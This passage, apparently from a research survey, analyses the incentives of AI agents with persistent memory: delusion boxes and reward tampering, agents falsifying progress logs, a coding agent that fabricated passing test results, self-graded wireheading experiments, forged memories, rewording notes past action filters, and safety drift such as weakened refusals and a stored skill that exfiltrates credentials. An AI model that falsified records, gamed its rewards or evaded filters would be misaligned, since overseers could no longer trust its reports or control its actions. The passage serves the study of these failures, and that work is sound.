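The knowledge-seeking agent learns most when its predictions fail. It already knows what observations its own program will produce, so using the box only keeps it from learning about the inner environment.

The other three agents lose different amounts of information by using the box. The reward-seeker can replace only the reward number in its observation, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer see it.

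Blindness matters if something threatens the agent. In a second version of the model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the best reward-seeker then behaves the same way as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as it survives. The hedonistic agent that adopts an easy utility function ends up in a similar position, but by changing its goal.

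### When a reward-seeker uses the box

The agent does not need to be certain that a box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

- If the agent tries the box, its expected reward is at least p, because a working box pays 1 and a missing one pays at least 0.
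- If it does not try the box, its expected reward is at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because honest work in a world without a box pays at most 1.

The agent will therefore try the box at the latest when

p > p·r̄ + (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work has a threshold of 1/1.5, or two thirds. At that probability, both bounds equal two thirds. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work has a threshold of about 0.91, so an agent that does well at the real task is slower to try the box.

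The threshold is conservative because the calculation makes worst-case assumptions about trying the box and best-case assumptions about leaving it alone. If honest work yielded 0.5 whether or not there was a box, the agent would try the box as soon as p passed 0.5. Exploration can also bring p close to 1, so the threshold may delay use of the box but does not prevent it.

The goal-seeker's threshold depends on time because its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes n steps and achieving it takes m, a probability p > 2^(n−m) is enough for the agent to use the box. With two steps to fake success and five to achieve it, any probability above one in eight is enough. The longer the real task takes compared with the fake, the less confident the agent has to be.

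Requiring proof before a rewrite does not help here. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box, since its proofs concern expected utility and using the box raises expected utility.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard replies that the trouble comes from computing utility directly from observations. In Hibbard's design, the agent infers a model of its environment from what it has done and seen, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to an owner caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner judges the dogs' happiness from a mental model, and watching a film does not change that judgement because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

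One of Hibbard's examples has three on/off switches, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but not r, and earns 1 at each step if it guesses r correctly. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that s has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent can also turn on a delusion box that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

With the box off, the agent always knows r, because r copies the previous value of s. With the box on, it has to rely on the pattern, and unseen errors accumulate. After 100 steps its best guess would be right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that this agent leaves the box off. False observations cannot raise its utility, and they deprive it of information it needs.

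Hibbard gives such examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe, before the agent has learned its model, what the agent should care about, and the description may match nothing in that model, or the wrong thing. If the environment were fully predictable, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe it, and would neither gain nor lose anything by using the box.

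Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the box as one case of tampering with the inputs to a reward function. The reward function itself stays as the designers wrote it, but the agent changes how its observations relate to the world:

action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward

Some changes in this relation are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing the relation outside the range the designers intended. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds game, the agent sees only four nearby cells, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal area.

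When the agent and the reward function share one camera, fake diamonds also hide things the agent may need to see, which weakens the incentive to fake them. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can show it fake diamonds and still see clearly.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine two remedies. One is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. This can avoid the problem in principle, provided some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In the extreme case, the function gives reward only while the agent follows that policy, but designers who could specify the policy would have little need for the reward function.

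The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The agent may then want to influence the predictive model that turns its observations into beliefs. A planner that considers future changes may want to preserve this model, while a planner that ignores them has no incentive to influence it. Both results assume that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's decisions. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering states where the interpretation is wrong.

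For an agent that starts each session with an empty context, many of those beliefs are stored in a file. If utility depends on what session 2 will believe about the machine, session 1 can raise utility by writing that the machine works, even if it is broken. The incentive disappears only if session 1 judges the outcome by its own present model, in which a false note leaves the machine broken. Hibbard's reply therefore has to specify which session's model is used to judge the outcome.

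### When a false record pays

A progress log shows both possibilities. Suppose a project has ten features, and session 1 finishes seven. Session 2 has time for the other three but works only on features that the log lists as unfinished. Session 1 can write a truthful log or mark all ten as done:

| What session 1's utility depends on | Truthful log | False log |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features marked done when session 1 ends | 0.7 | 1 |
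| Share of features that work when session 2 ends | 1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, there is a path from the log to utility that does not run through session 2's decisions:

W → M → U

A false log benefits the agent in the same way as a false reward from the box. In the second row, however, the log affects utility only through a reader with the same goal, so session 1 gains only by making the log more informative, as shown earlier. A false entry would hide from that reader work that still needs doing.

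The timing of the scoring also matters. If a user counts the marks only after session 2, a truthful log also reaches 1, so falsifying the log only saves effort. The incentive to falsify is strongest when the log is scored before anyone has had time to finish the work.

An agent with two files is like the robot whose reward function has its own camera. The agent can falsify the log that the user scores while keeping accurate private notes. With a single shared file, it gains less from lying, because a false entry also misleads the agent in its next session.

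A false note can still help a reader who shares the writer's goal if that reader makes predictable mistakes. People set their watches five minutes fast for this reason. If later sessions always begin their final checks too late, session 1 could gain by recording the deadline as a day earlier than it is. This works only if the later sessions take the recorded date literally.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the path from record to reward by training two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one condition, a model answered a question and graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from the true quality of the answer. A third condition had no self-grading.

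The effect was largest when the models summarised a news article in one sentence. Llama's reward from its own grades rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when training ignored the grade. More than half of the gap was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. The models inflated their grades much less when judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clearer.

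Nobody read these grades later, so the experiment shows only that models learn to exploit a direct path from their own report to reward. Africa and Ting also warn that removing this path may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades because the grades influence whether people trust or deploy them. With a progress log, the equivalent path would run from the log through the user to some later benefit.

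### Why a note differs from the box

An agent can use the box without being deceived by it. The agent chose the program d, so it can know exactly how the observation differs from the truth. The false reward still counts because utility is the reward number itself. Similarly, if someone scores a log, its writer can falsify it without believing the false entries.

A note can affect a later decision only by changing what its reader believes. If session 1 knows that module B is faulty, writes "A", and then does the repair itself, it will still repair B. The note can mislead the agent only once the context is gone and the agent has forgotten writing it. In the diagram, deception is possible because there is no arrow from the fault F to the repair R.

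For the note to mislead its reader, the reader must have forgotten what it knew when it wrote the note. If session 2 remembered typing "A" but not the fault report, the memory would add nothing to what it can read in the file. To recognize that the note is misleading, it would have to remember the report or its own intention to mislead. Such a reader is forgetful but not necessarily absent-minded, since it may know that it is session 2.

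A note is also weaker than a delusion box because the box controls everything the agent observes, while an agent reading a note can still see other evidence, such as smoke coming from module B. An agent that can edit its scaffold gets closer to a delusion box. For instance, an extension to Pi can replace the result of a tool call. If session 1 wrote an extension that reported every test as passed, later sessions would receive false observations from it and would not remember writing it.

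### The fabricated test log

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the search over self-editing agents described in the last section, reports that one coding agent wrote a log that appeared to show unit tests running and passing, when none had run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later relied on it to conclude that its code changes had passed.

The technical paper on the system reproduces one such text. It contains a command, results for six tests and a cheerful commentary that ends with the claim that the test suite has verified the fix. This supports Sakana AI's statement that the model carried on as though the tests had passed. The model wrote the text at one step and read it at the next, within a single context, so the text served as a scratchpad rather than as notes kept between sessions.

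Sakana AI lists the episode among cases in which the system "hacked its reward function". The causal structure points to an error instead. The agent's score came from the benchmark's own tests of the finished code, and nothing scored the log. The log could affect the score only by this route:

log → agent's next decisions → code → score

Along this route, the agent benefits from an accurate log. A false log hides mistakes the agent could still have fixed, so an agent choosing well would have run the tests.

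The circumstances fit this reading. The paper reports that the model tended to invent tool results when its context was very long and included all earlier tool calls and outputs. A system trained to continue text may simply have continued the pattern. The paper calls this hallucination and reserves "objective hacking" for the agent that removed the detector's markers, whose edit did raise the score.

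If the model's earlier training rewarded transcripts that merely looked successful, its fabrication could be a habit left by an incentive that no longer applies. An experimenter could test for a present incentive by counting the log towards the score in some runs and not in others, as Africa and Ting did with grades. If fabrication were more common when the log counted, the present incentive would explain the extra cases.

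### Can the reader detect a false memory?

The agent that trusted its own test log read it carelessly. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask how well a perfect reader could do. Their agents have unlimited computing power, but the environment holds their memory and can change it. At each step, the environment gives the agent a list of its past observations and actions, and this list may be fake.

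A deterministic agent has one way to check a recorded history, which is to work out what its policy would have done after each observation and compare that with the recorded action. If any action differs, the history must be false. For example, if an agent always names the faulty module in its notes, a history in which it learned that B was faulty but wrote "A" cannot be real.

Passing the check proves much less. If someone changes both the fault report and the note from B to A, the history is consistent but false. The check can expose an altered observation only if the true policy would have responded to it differently.

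Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can alter an agent's memory any number of times and still leave a consistent history. Their environment lets the agent act normally for N steps, deletes the last N/2 steps from memory, alters the last remaining observation, and repeats. Every remembered action is one the agent would have taken, so checking the actions for consistency does not reveal the tampering. With N = 10, after 100 steps the agent remembers 50 of them, and the environment has tampered with its memory ten times.

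A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but it would not make every agent safe. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still give reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents an unlimited number of false histories of the right length. These agents eventually become predictable in some environments, and an environment that can predict an agent's actions can write a false history that the agent will accept. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable, so an environment should be able to fool it only a finite number of times. Orseau and Ring present these last results as arguments with some gaps, not as proofs.

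Their third theorem shows that choosing at random can beat every deterministic policy when the environment controls memory. In a version with two actions, the environment shows the agent the same memory at steps 2 and 3. From step 3 onwards, it gives a reward of 1 for any action that differs from the one at step 2. Otherwise it gives no reward and shows the same memory again. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when shown the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin at each step gets 0.5 on average. The absent-minded driver benefits from choosing at random for a similar reason.

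However, randomness weakens the consistency check. If an agent might have written either "A" or "B", finding the less likely one in its history doesn't show that the history is false. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy should check its history.

### "Would I have written this?"

This open question applies to language models because they usually choose their output by sampling. A model has some chance of producing almost any short note, so when it later reads one, it can rarely prove from the wording that it didn't write it. It can only estimate whether the note is more likely to come from its own earlier session than from another source.

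Something like this comparison takes place inside the network. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave every model all the responses. Each model's entropy was lower on its own responses than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

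Part of the explanation is an internal signal of how unlikely each incoming word was under the model's own predictions. This signal resembles the consistency check, but it gives a degree of surprise rather than a verdict. However, predictable text causes little surprise whoever wrote it, and a note such as "module A is faulty" contains few words that could reveal its author. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models use a different mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote a text.

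A second kind of check compares text with an earlier intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can distinguish intended from unintended outputs by consulting their internal states from before the text appeared. A model that opens last week's file in a new session has no such states, so it cannot check the file this way.

When researchers ask models directly whether they wrote a text, the results depend on how they ask. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the text appeared in a user's message than when it appeared as their own earlier turn. A session reading its memory usually judges one text alone, which is the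 harder case.

Models also tended to claim text that they judged to be good. Their accuracy at recognizing their own text was nearly perfect against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. Quality did not fully explain the results, since most models still did slightly better than chance against models with equal ratings. But a model with this tendency could accept a polished forgery as its own and reject a rough note it had written.

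Training can change which text a model identifies as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim to have written text by another model, Qwen 3.0 30B. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers by several models, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 positions higher than before the training.

High accuracy can also be misleading if one answer is nearly always right. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), each of ten models had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. Memory files may have the opposite imbalance. If almost every note is genuine, a model that always claims authorship will score well but never catch a false note.

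The closest evidence on altered records comes from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They inserted text into a model's side of a conversation, such as a stated preference for blockbuster games when the model consistently preferred indie games. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared. It never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

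Recognition was less reliable in records of agents' work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify successful coding runs as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 identified almost no records as its own, and rejected even most of its own successful runs. Some apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had added. If the preference for success extends to runs that were only reported as successful, a false report of passing tests is the kind of record a model would most readily accept as its own.

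Models also seldom mention inserted text unprompted. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues simply asked models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the insertions. Yet models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. A model may therefore resist a false note because it disagrees with the content, regardless of who it thinks wrote the note.

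A rough calculation shows how much a failure to notice anything is worth. Suppose one note in ten comes from an outsider, and the reader recognises 35% of these and never disowns a genuine note. If it raises no objection to a note, the probability that an outsider wrote it is

(0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9) ≈ 0.067

The risk has fallen only from 10% to 6.7%. If outsiders' notes are always false and acting on one reduces utility by 1 unit, repeating the work behind the note is still worthwhile whenever the effort reduces utility by less than 0.067 units.

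Even if an agent could recognize its own writing perfectly, it would learn only who wrote a note, not whether the note was accurate. An outsider could use the same model to write a note that reads much like the agent's own. A developer could also replace the model between sessions, and the new model might then find genuine notes that it would not have written. The coding agent that invented six passing tests did write its log, so it would have been right to answer yes to "Would I have written this?", but it would still have had to run the tests to learn whether its code worked.

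## Whether training rewards a write for its later effects

A note can help a later session even if training never rewarded the agent for that help. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, but only if the training program credits the reward to those actions. The credit span is the length of time over which the program does this.

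To find out what training encourages, an analyst should include utility nodes only for the rewards that training credits to the decision. The diagram then represents what the learning algorithm optimises. Langlois and Everitt point out that this may differ from the true causal structure of the situation.

Suppose that writing the note in the two-module example takes time and reduces session 1's reward by 0.1. The note raises session 2's expected reward from 0.6 to 1. If training credits session 1 with a share λ of session 2's reward, the expected gain from writing is

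0.4λ − 0.1

Training favours the note if λ is above 0.25. If λ is 0, training discourages the note, even though the agent would do better over the two sessions with it. If the share is multiplied by 0.8 with each session, training favours a note that the agent will use six sessions later (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) but not one it will use seven sessions later (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

If writing did not lower the reward and λ were 0, training would on average push the model neither toward writing nor away from it. The model would keep whatever tendency to write it already had.

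### Memory-R1: credit through a fixed reader

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model, the memory manager, to maintain a memory of long conversations. When a new fact comes up, it adds, updates or deletes an entry, or leaves the memory unchanged. A second model, the answer agent, then uses the memory to answer a question. The manager's reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label individual operations as right or wrong.

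The answer agent stays frozen while the manager trains, so it is a chance node in the manager's diagram:

operation → memory → answer → reward

The manager therefore learns to write for one particular reader. If that reader did not use the memory, every operation would get the same reward and the manager would learn nothing.

Each training example combines one turn of a conversation, a memory built from earlier turns, and the questions linked to that turn. Training doesn't count any effects a write has after those questions. In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained memory manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted Buddy, while the trained one recorded both dogs. Training would penalise the deletion if the linked question asked how many dogs Andrew has, but not if it asked for the newest dog's name.

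Yan and colleagues trained their system on only 152 questions. When it used Llama-3.1-8B, a judging model marked 62.7% of its answers to held-out questions as correct, compared with 45.7% for Mem0, which chooses its memory operations without such training. Better writing to memory explains only part of this difference, since the figure was 47.8% when the answer agent was untrained.

### AgeMem: credit across a reset

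Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, train a single model, AgeMem, to do both the writing and the reading. Each training run has three stages:

1. The model sees background information in casual conversation and can store some of it.
2. The scaffold clears the context but keeps the memory, then adds irrelevant messages.
3. The model receives a question and can retrieve what it stored.

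The reset makes the first and last stages resemble two sessions. At the end, the training program calculates a total reward, compares it with the totals from other runs of the same task, and applies the result to every step in all three stages. A write before the reset therefore receives credit for an answer given after the reset, but not for anything later.

The total also includes rewards for the memory operations themselves. One is the share of stored entries that a language model, given the question and the expected answer, rates as high quality. Another is a bonus for updating or deleting at least one entry. The diagram has three paths:

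- write → memory → answer → reward
- write → quality rating → reward
- update or delete → bonus

An edit earns the bonus whether or not it helps. Training raised the Qwen2.5-7B model's average number of updates per task from 0 to 0.13 and of deletions from 0 to 0.08, but these counts do not show whether the edits were useful. Together, the extra rewards improved answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the judge's score was 0.544 with them and 0.509 when training rewarded only the answer.

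Yu and colleagues trained the model only on HotpotQA but tested it on five sets of tasks, including simulated household chores. It scored 42.0 on average, compared with 33.4 for the same system without reinforcement learning and 28.1 for a model with no memory.

### AtomMem: credit within one task

Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, treat memory as a part of the environment that the agent can control. The agent reads a long collection of documents in chunks of about 4,000 tokens. At each chunk it can create, read, update or delete entries, and at the end it must answer from memory alone. The memory is empty at the start of every task, so no arrow leads from one task's memory to the next:

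write 1 → M1 → write 2 → M2 → … → answer → reward

The only reward comes at the end. The training program runs each task several times and gives run i the score

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is that run's reward and r̄ is the average for the group. It applies this score to every token in the run, including the memory operations. If one run in four succeeds, everything in that run gets a score of 0.75 and everything in the other three gets −0.25.

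Training therefore makes a useless note in the successful run more likely, along with the useful ones. This should average out over many tasks, because useful notes appear more often in successful runs. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring each entry's contribution would be more precise, and they leave that to later work.

Keeping the memory between tasks would not by itself extend the credit span. All the runs in a group would start with the same notes. If those notes raised every run's reward by the same amount, the group's average would rise equally and the scores would not change. Either way, the earlier session that wrote the notes would receive no credit.

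Training raised AtomMem's average score across its tests from 50.3 to 58.8. Huo and colleagues trained it on collections of 200 documents, or about seven chunks. With 800 documents, or about 28 chunks, its HotpotQA score fell only from 77.8 to 72.9.

### MemCon: benefits that earn no credit

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the memory from one task to the next. The language model's weights stay frozen, while a small controller called MemCon learns during use how to manage the memory. It can retrieve more or fewer entries, insert a plan that worked before, merge or forget entries, or do nothing.

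When a task ends, the controller receives a reward r, which is positive for success and negative for failure. If it made m decisions during the task, decision j receives credit of

γ^(m−j) r

With γ = 0.9, the first of ten decisions receives about 39% of the reward. No reward from a later task reaches any of them. Jiang and colleagues point out that maintenance, meaning merging and forgetting entries, may therefore help later tasks without receiving credit for it. The true diagram has two paths, but training credits only the upper one:

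maintenance → memory → rest of this task → this task's reward

maintenance → memory → later tasks → later rewards

They compared four versions of the system on a sequence of 400 tasks:

| Version | Success, tasks 1–100 | Success, tasks 301–400 | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory settings | 44% | 45% | 46.0% |
| Controller without maintenance | 47% | 56% | 53.8% |
| Full controller | 46% | 64% | 56.8% |
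| Full controller, with credit from later tasks | 46% | 65% | 57.3% |

Maintenance slightly hurt performance at first and clearly helped by the end, as one would expect if most of its benefit came in later tasks. But when credit from those later tasks was added, the agent solved only two more of the 400 tasks.

One likely reason is that the controller kept performing maintenance without that credit. It tries every available action in an unfamiliar situation, and it treats growth in the memory as a change of situation. Two of its nine actions are maintenance, so it would choose maintenance 22% of the time at random. In the last hundred tasks, it did so 14.6% of the time. Exploration could therefore have accounted for much of the maintenance, and some of the maintenance may also have helped within the same task.

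### Three training regimes

| Regime | Rewards that training credits to a write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory emptied after each task | Those that come later in the same task | AtomMem |
| Credit along a chain of tasks | Those of later tasks, up to the end of the chain | MemCon with credit from later tasks |
| Memory added in deployment to a model trained without it | None | The frozen language model that MemCon serves |

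AgeMem falls between the first two rows, since its credit crosses a reset but serves a single question.

When developers add memory only in deployment, the training diagram has no path from a write to any reward. The model may still write to memory. Before reinforcement learning, AgeMem's version of Qwen2.5-7B added 0.92 entries per task, and Qwen3-4B added 2.49. AgeMem prompted the models to manage memory actively, so instruction-following is enough to explain these writes.

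The missing path does support the narrower prediction that training gave the model no direct reason to sacrifice reward in one task for the sake of another. Even this prediction could fail if learned habits generalise. A model that has learned to leave good notes for its next step may do the same for its next task, because nothing in its context shows where credit stopped during training.

There is good evidence that memory habits carry over to new material. AtomMem handled inputs four times as long as those in training, AgeMem carried over from question answering to household chores, and Memory-R1 improved results on two other sets of conversations without further training. In all these tests, however, the memory served the task the researchers were scoring, so the tests do not show whether a model would accept a worse result now to help a later task.

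A habit that is harmless in training can also become harmful when the memory persists. Once AtomMem's agent had all the facts it needed, it wrote its conclusion over entries it considered useless. This is harmless if the scaffold is about to empty the memory, but in a persistent memory it could destroy facts that the next task needs. The agent also learned little in training about what is safe to delete, since disabling deletion lowered its scores by at most 1.3 points. Emptying the memory, which developers may also do as a safeguard, removes both the reward for helping later tasks and the penalty for harming them.

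An experimenter could separate habit from planning by telling a model in some runs that its memory will survive the current task, and in others that the scaffold will erase it. A model acting from habit would write much the same notes in both cases. One that took later tasks into account would write fewer when it expected the notes to be erased, especially if writing them reduced its reward.

### Incentives that a learning algorithm hides

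*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined a general version of this problem before memory tools for language models became common. It studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own later inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

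They call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if not. The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In these terms, an incentive to write for the next task is present whenever useful notes persist, but a short credit span may hide it.

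Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner should ignore such an incentive. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is larger than the added error, the learner lowers its total error over the two steps by making a worse prediction now.

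The other test is closer to writing notes. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward, much as writing a note takes time now and saves it later. The learner is supposed to maximise only its current reward, so it passes if it defects.

Simple learning algorithms passed both tests, but many learners failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that cooperated in earlier rounds is doing better when the learners are compared, so it is more likely to be copied. Each round's reward is unchanged, but selection acts on results that depend on earlier rounds. Selection among code edits can extend the credit span in the same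 way, as can a developer who chooses between models by their performance over months with the same memory.

Q-learning also failed in some cases, even without a population. One possible cause is correlation between successive moves. In an invented example, the reward for cooperating is 2 if the previous move was cooperation and 0 if it was defection, while the reward for defecting is 3 or 1 respectively. Defecting therefore always adds 1. But if the learner repeats its previous move 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 when it defects. A learner that compares these averages will attribute the benefit of earlier cooperation to its current move. Similarly, an agent that usually leaves notes also usually finds them, so training could attribute the benefit of an earlier note to the one the agent is writing now.

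Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it does not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in both small tests but not in a simulated news recommender. It may also work poorly when sessions share weights, because a model that leaves good notes for other copies of itself will also find the good notes they leave.

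These experiments used simple learners in artificial environments. They show how changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same. They don't show how often this happens with language models.

### When something changes the agent's action

A scaffold may block a write, and a user may edit one before the agent reads it again. As described earlier, direct search over policies learns to account for such changes, and so does Sarsa if it updates on the executed action. Q-learning does not, nor does Sarsa if it updates on the selected action. Langlois and Everitt separate the policy π from the action that actually takes place. They write

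P_A(a | π, s)

for the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent has policy π. In an ordinary problem, this is just the probability that the policy gives to a.

When nothing interferes with the agent's actions, the objectives of all these methods have the same optimal behaviour. Suppose, however, that an agent gets a reward of 1 for deleting an old note and must first choose a folder to work in. In the supervised folder, a filter blocks nine deletions in ten. The other folder has no filter, but working there reduces the reward by 0.2. The true expected reward is 0.1 in the supervised folder and 0.8 in the other.

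Q-learning assigns the supervised folder a value of 1, because its update treats the best action there as certain to go ahead. It assigns the other folder 0.8, so the agent chooses the supervised folder and usually fails. Sarsa gives the same result if its update uses the selected action. If it uses the executed action instead, it assigns the supervised folder 0.1 and the agent learns to avoid it. Direct search also learns to avoid the supervised folder.

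Both versions of Sarsa learn about the policy they are currently following, but only one accounts for the changes. This rules out researchers' earlier explanation that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about its current policy, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does.

The training used for AgeMem and AtomMem compares runs by the rewards they earn, which makes it more like direct search than Q-learning. If a filter blocked certain notes during such training, the model could learn to reword them so that they passed. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent similarly learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions. A filter that developers add only after training would not create this pressure to reword notes, unless they then select or retrain models by how well they perform with the filter in place.

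## What experiments with memory-keeping agents show

An agent's notes can change how it behaves in later sessions, even if training gave it no reason to try to influence those sessions. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour caused by accumulated notes, whether or not the agent wrote any of them to produce that change. Researchers can detect drift by comparing an agent's behaviour before and after it builds up a memory. To show that the agent is acting on an incentive, they also need evidence that it would write something different if its notes were going to have a different effect.

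### Coding advice that weakened refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves as they work. One was SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and practised on SWE-bench problems for three rounds. The researchers then put its strategies in the context window and asked it to write harmful code. In another condition, they also told it to treat the strategies only as references and to decide independently.

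| | No memory | With its strategies | With strategies marked as references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

This is drift, because refusing harmful requests has no effect on a SWE-bench score:

strategies → later attempts → score

strategies → refusals

No path leads from refusals to the score, so an agent working for the score has no incentive to weaken them. The experiment does not show what about the strategies weakened refusals. A context full of coding advice might make any request look like another coding task, and if so, strategies from a different agent would have the same effect. The warning recovered only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost.

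In a second set of experiments, agents could see in memory which actions had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case where reassurance had earned good feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In an average of 71.8% of cases, seven models chose actions that had worked before but harmed someone's interests. None of them did so without the histories. Instructing the models to treat memories as references reduced the average to 51.4%.

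The researchers wrote these histories, so the results concern how agents read a memory, not why they write one. If an agent aims for good ratings, it has an incentive to influence the next rating, and it can learn how from the history. The experiment gives no evidence that the agent also has an incentive to influence the history.

Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the history came from the agent's own work. Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By contrast, when the researchers trained models on data the models had generated, safety declined slowly over 200 training steps.

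The refund is a plausible cause of the collapse, but the evidence is mainly the order of events in the log. Rerunning the later rounds without the record of the refund would test this. Even if the refund was the cause, the agent may have granted it only to please the customer, without considering what it would learn from the refund in later rounds.

### Tools and workflows

Agents can carry a mistake from one task to another through the tools they store. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive that could write files outside its folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time. This total includes 34.5% of cases where the stored tool was vulnerable and 31%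 where the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

These figures would be more informative if compared with the rate for agents that start with the second task, since models also write insecure code from scratch. An agent that wanted its first task done had no reason to leave a vulnerability for later, so carelessness is enough to explain the vulnerabilities.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls. After 20 rounds of search on ordinary programming problems, the best arrangement had the model write three answers and then choose one. On requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful.

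Repetition alone could account for most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the choosing step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is close to the observed 5.6%, though repeated attempts at the same request are probably not fully independent. The search selected for programming scores, which refusals did not affect, so the loss of refusals was a side effect.

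### Unsafe procedures that outlast the request

A stored procedure can also carry someone else's harmful request into a harmless task. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program Git. The user wants the hook to send local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Much later, in a new session, the agent is asked for the project's standard hooks, follows the skill, and installs a hook that sends the files out.

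For an unsafe skill to affect later tasks, the system has to write it, a later session has to retrieve it, and the agent has to follow it. Mao and colleagues built a test environment that records each of these steps separately. It clears all files and conversation after every task and keeps only the skill library, so any lasting change must come through the library.

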